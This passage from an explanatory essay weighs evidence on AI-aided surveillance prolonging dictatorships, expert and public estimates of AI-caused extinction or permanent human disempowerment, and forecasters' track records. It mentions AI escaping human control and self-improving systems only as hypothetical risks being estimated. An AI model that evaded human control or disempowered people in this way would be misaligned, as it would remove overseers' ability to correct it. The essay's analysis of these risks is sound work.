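All this evidence predates ChatGPT. Police can use face-recognition software to identify people at a protest, but not to read the messages in which those people decided to go. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that state surveillance tools, including a Russian system called Oculus that scans for banned content, already use abilities now common in language models, such as sorting text and mapping social networks. Newer systems may therefore prevent more protests than Beraja and colleagues measured. But they may also prompt people to organise more carefully, so nobody can work out the size of the effect from the older studies.

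### Whether watched regimes last longer

A regime can face fewer protests without lasting much longer. If the invented dictatorship with five equal risks cut only its risk of revolt by a quarter, it would have an even chance of lasting about 14 and a half years instead of 14. The gain would be larger if surveillance also exposed disloyal officers, but the Chinese studies did not measure whether it does.

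East Germany had no major unrest between the uprising of 1953 and the protests of 1989. The Stasi expanded greatly after 1953, which may partly explain the calm. But Soviet forces remained in the country, and *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) says the 1953 uprising would arguably have brought down the regime if they had not intervened. The Berlin Wall also trapped people who would otherwise have left. *A Glimpse of Freedom* found that places the Western Allies had briefly occupied in 1945, before handing them to the Soviet Union, were about 15 percentage points more likely to see protests in 1953. Even a short experience of different rulers seems to have affected people's willingness to resist eight years later.

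Comparing many countries tests more directly whether surveillance prolongs regimes. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Digital Dictators", the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships had collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had, on average, used significantly more digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. This is some evidence that digital repression helps regimes last, but the comparison can't show how much the technology contributed, because a rich, well-organised dictatorship is more likely to survive anyway and can also afford better technology.

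Several governments have fallen despite monitoring their people, though they had very different amounts of it.

- **Bangladesh, August 2024.** Sheikh Hasina had ruled for 15 years. Her government had a national centre for intercepting calls and internet traffic, and had bought foreign spying equipment. It also shut down the internet for several days during student protests, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. Hasina fled after the army made clear that it would not fire on the crowds.
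- **Syria, December 2024.** Bashar al-Assad's regime had long used digital tools to spy on its citizens, as well as a feared secret police. It collapsed in under two weeks when armed rebels advanced and its soldiers stopped fighting.
- **Nepal, September 2025.** The government blocked 26 social media platforms, which helped to set off protests led by young people. The police shot 19 protesters dead on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned the next day. This is a poor test of surveillance, because Nepal was a democracy with modest means of monitoring people.

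Bangladesh and Syria are good evidence that ordinary digital surveillance can't save a regime whose army will no longer defend it. Iran's forces, by contrast, still defended their regime in January 2026. The Bangladeshi and Syrian cases are much weaker evidence about a future regime that has replaced its soldiers with machines.

A list of fallen governments also leaves out the cases where surveillance worked. If the police arrest an organiser before anyone gathers, there may be no uprising to report.

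### What would show that a regime is permanent

Police have used face recognition on a large scale for little more than a decade, so nobody can yet have observed it keeping a regime in power for a century. Researchers could still learn something from many regimes over a shorter time. A regime with a risk of falling of about 0.35 per cent a year has an even chance of lasting 200 years. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was no higher than that, researchers would need to observe about 870 regime-years (one regime for one year is one regime-year) without a collapse.

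| Even odds of lasting | Highest yearly risk | Regime-years needed without a collapse | Wait if there are 20 such regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | about 220 | 11 years |
| 200 years | 0.35% | about 870 | 43 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | about 4,300 | 216 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the risk stays the same from year to year and that regimes fall independently. In 1989, several communist governments collapsed within months of each other. A few quiet decades would also reveal little about rare dangers, such as a disputed succession or a lost war. By 1988, East Germany had gone 35 years without a major uprising, yet its communist government collapsed the following year.

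Waiting 43 years to find out would be unwise, so researchers should track how regimes cope with the events that usually end them. They could list every mass protest, attempted coup and ruler's death in the world's dictatorships, and record how much surveillance the regime had before each crisis. If regimes with heavy surveillance survived protests more often but were no more likely to survive coups and successions, surveillance would be extending their rule without making it permanent. If they began to survive all three almost every time, the fear of lock-in would have much stronger support.

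These comparisons would also have to separate the effect of the technology from the strength of the regimes that buy it. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese face-recognition companies. Researchers could look for governments that got the technology early or late for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a sudden export ban, and compare how long they stayed in power.

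The most important thing to measure is how many people a ruler still needs to carry out orders. Researchers could track the number of police, soldiers and censors per head of population, and how many of them would have to refuse an order before the government could no longer carry it out. If a ruler came to need almost nobody because machines reliably obeyed, past uprisings would no longer be good evidence of whether the next one could succeed.

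## How likely people think these outcomes are

There has never been a centuries-long AI tyranny or a human extinction caused by AI, so estimates of how likely they are have to rely on people's judgement. Researchers and pollsters have collected many such judgements, mostly about the future of privacy, the risk of catastrophe, or how soon AI will reach some level of ability. Writers often quote a forecast about one of these as if it settled another.

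### Privacy

Fewer forecasts cover privacy than the other outcomes. In late 2023 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) polled the American public and canvassed hundreds of technology experts about AI's effects by 2040. Large shares of both groups were worried about privacy. In a Pew Research Center survey in May 2023, 81 per cent of Americans who had heard of AI expected companies to use it to handle personal information in ways people would not be comfortable with.

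These answers fit the mildest claim about privacy, that it will erode. They don't show how many people expect privacy to become impossible, because someone who expects more intrusive advertising would give the same answer as someone who expects total exposure.

Elon University's newer canvassing, *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), is even less specific. It reports that 82 per cent of experts expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years. That role could be good or bad. According to The Center Square, Elon invited more than 4,000 experts and only 386 answered any questions, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

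The national polls of 2026 have mostly been about the speed and control of AI, so they show what people want rather than what they expect to happen. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of these polls, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on one of the newest polls, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

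### Extinction and loss of control

The best-known survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| What the researchers had to estimate | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
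|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row describes only one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, but the gap probably also arises because mentioning loss of control makes a particular disaster easier to imagine. The exact figures mean little if a few extra words can double the answer.

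The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. They looked for signs that worried people were more likely to reply, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but they couldn't observe the opinions of people who didn't reply, which may have been different.

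Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that existential risk was not their main concern. This is compatible with Grace and colleagues' results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already a problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the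 AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't show how likely they think extinction is either, because someone could want a halt even if they put the risk at 2 per cent.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 73 per cent of the researchers said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This is weak evidence about whether such a regime would be permanent, because a ruler can use AI this way for ten years and then fall.

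The public sounds more pessimistic than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" may mean a 10 per cent chance to one person and 60 per cent to another, so these answers can't be converted into a probability.

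### Estimates by individuals

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers today's models low-risk but fears later systems that improve themselves, for which he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan.

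Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk of AI wiping people out below 0.01 per cent, which he considers lower than the risk from an asteroid. He said so before the current generation of models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, though he has also said 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for his colleagues' opinions. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award and both know the technology extremely well, yet Hinton's higher estimate is more than 5,000 times LeCun's.

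"Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, hold views closer to LeCun's. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts who took part gave a median of 3 per cent.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people take Hubinger's number as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. The same objection applies to LeCun's number, though people cite it less often as an example of false precision.

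Some sceptics decline to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. If sceptics are more likely than others to decline, published estimates will overstate how pessimistic the profession is.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Among well-known forecasting groups, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

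Their methods mostly extend recent trends and give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up influenced them most. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason not to trust the new dates too much.

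The group's predictions have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75 per cent.

Most other forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI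 solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and models scored 82.

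Some published figures are also easy to misread. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23 per cent, which the panel's report first presented as the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. An expert who thought rapid progress very unlikely could still have answered 23 per cent if they expected about a quarter of the panel to say it had happened.

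### Why being wrong about ability says little about harm

People can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its dangers. Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A score on a mathematics test depends almost entirely on the AI, but harm also depends on how organisations adopt it and on whether laws, rivals and angry citizens stop them.

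Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to run a police state would exist by 2035, and a 10 per cent chance that some large country would use it that way if it did. The overall chance would be 5 per cent. If the forecaster now considers such AI almost certain by 2035, the overall chance rises to nearly 10 per cent. Todd's results are a reason to revise the first number. Their effect on the second is unclear, because faster progress gives society less time to prepare but may also produce better defences.

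So a superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow progress should raise their estimate, but one who expected people to keep control of even very capable machines has less reason to.

### Multiplying the steps

Many arguments about catastrophe require several steps to all happen, like the four steps from AI's new powers of discovery to lasting harm. If, for example, each of four steps had a 50 per cent chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

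The steps in a real chain are rarely independent. A government that breaks the law to collect everyone's messages is more likely than most to use them against its critics. Suppose the first step still has a 50 per cent chance, but each later step is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four happening is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26 per cent.

Suppose an outcome requires four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance when considered alone. Each step after the first is 80 per cent likely if the one before it occurred and 20 per cent likely if it did not. Someone who asks four experts about one step each and multiplies their answers would get 6 per cent, when the right answer is 26 per cent. The experts need to say how likely their step is if all the earlier ones have happened.

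A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as engineered diseases or a slow loss of human influence. If two other routes each had a 10 per cent chance and all three were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 per cent. If the same conditions tended to cause all three, the combined chance would be lower, and could be as low as the 26 per cent for the original chain alone.

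Countermeasures reduce the total probability. Suppose the estimate of 26 per cent ignored a one-in-five chance, after each of the first three steps, that a court, an election or a new defence would end the process. Including those chances cuts the total to about 13 per cent. But the countermeasures may not be independent either, since a government that has captured the courts will find it easier to cancel an election. And if the 80 per cent figures already allowed for people fighting back, this adjustment would count their resistance twice.

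Splitting a story into more steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of 35 per cent, and few people feel comfortable writing down 99 per cent even where it is justified. But a vivid story makes an outcome look more likely, as the answers to Grace and colleagues' third question suggest.

### Why no single number is defensible

Anyone giving a single figure for "the risk from AI" must first choose an outcome. Hubinger estimated the chance that everybody dies within ten years. Grace and colleagues included permanent disempowerment, and most of their respondents estimated the risk over no fixed period. A two-century dictatorship in one country would count as civilisational harm but not as human extinction. Averaging estimates of different events does not give the probability of any of them.

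The researchers' median answer was 5 per cent, but their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. People can therefore make the same answers sound more or less alarming by choosing which average to quote.

Waiting, the usual way to settle a dispute between forecasters, hardly works here. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent and LeCun's 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, and treats both as estimates for the next decade. If humanity survives the decade, that person's confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the disaster happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

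The estimates also depend on what people do after hearing them. A warning that leads to a treaty may prevent the event it predicted, as some warnings about privacy did. A useful forecast would therefore specify the policy it assumes, for example by giving the chance of catastrophe by 2040 with and without an agreement to slow development.

None of this makes the risk zero, and governments often have to act on poor estimates. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending a good deal on safety. Disagreement about the probability matters much more for drastic measures, such as halting AI development or monitoring everyone.

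### Forecasts that could be scored by 2031

Forecasts about AI's abilities will be the first that can be checked. By the start of 2028 it should be fairly clear whether AI can outperform top experts at virtually every task. The forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" will be harder to judge, because companies are unlikely to dismiss all their researchers to show that AI can replace them. An independent evaluator could give human teams and AI systems the same research problems and compare the results.

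Privacy forecasts could be almost as definite. People could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2031, a publicly available model will correctly name more than half of a random sample of pseudonymous volunteers, with at least 99 per cent of its guesses correct. They could also forecast whether Congress will require a warrant before federal agencies buy location data, or whether court records or leaked documents will show that a government has used a language model to read most of its population's messages. The last forecast would be biased towards "no" because the government would try to keep the surveillance secret.

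Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors found that 37 of 91 dictatorships fell between 2000 and 2017. At that rate, about one in seven would fall in any five years, which gives forecasts about tyranny a rough baseline. Anyone who thinks AI already protects these regimes would need to predict a specific lower rate. For gradual disempowerment, forecasters could predict the share of American GDP that goes to workers' pay in 2031.

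One correct prediction proves little, so researchers would need dozens of predictions from each person. A common way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and the result, so a 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A lower average is better. Someone who scored well on police use of AI, new privacy laws and falling dictatorships would deserve more attention on lasting tyranny than someone who had only been right about mathematics tests. But even the first person's estimate of what happens over two centuries would be mostly guesswork.
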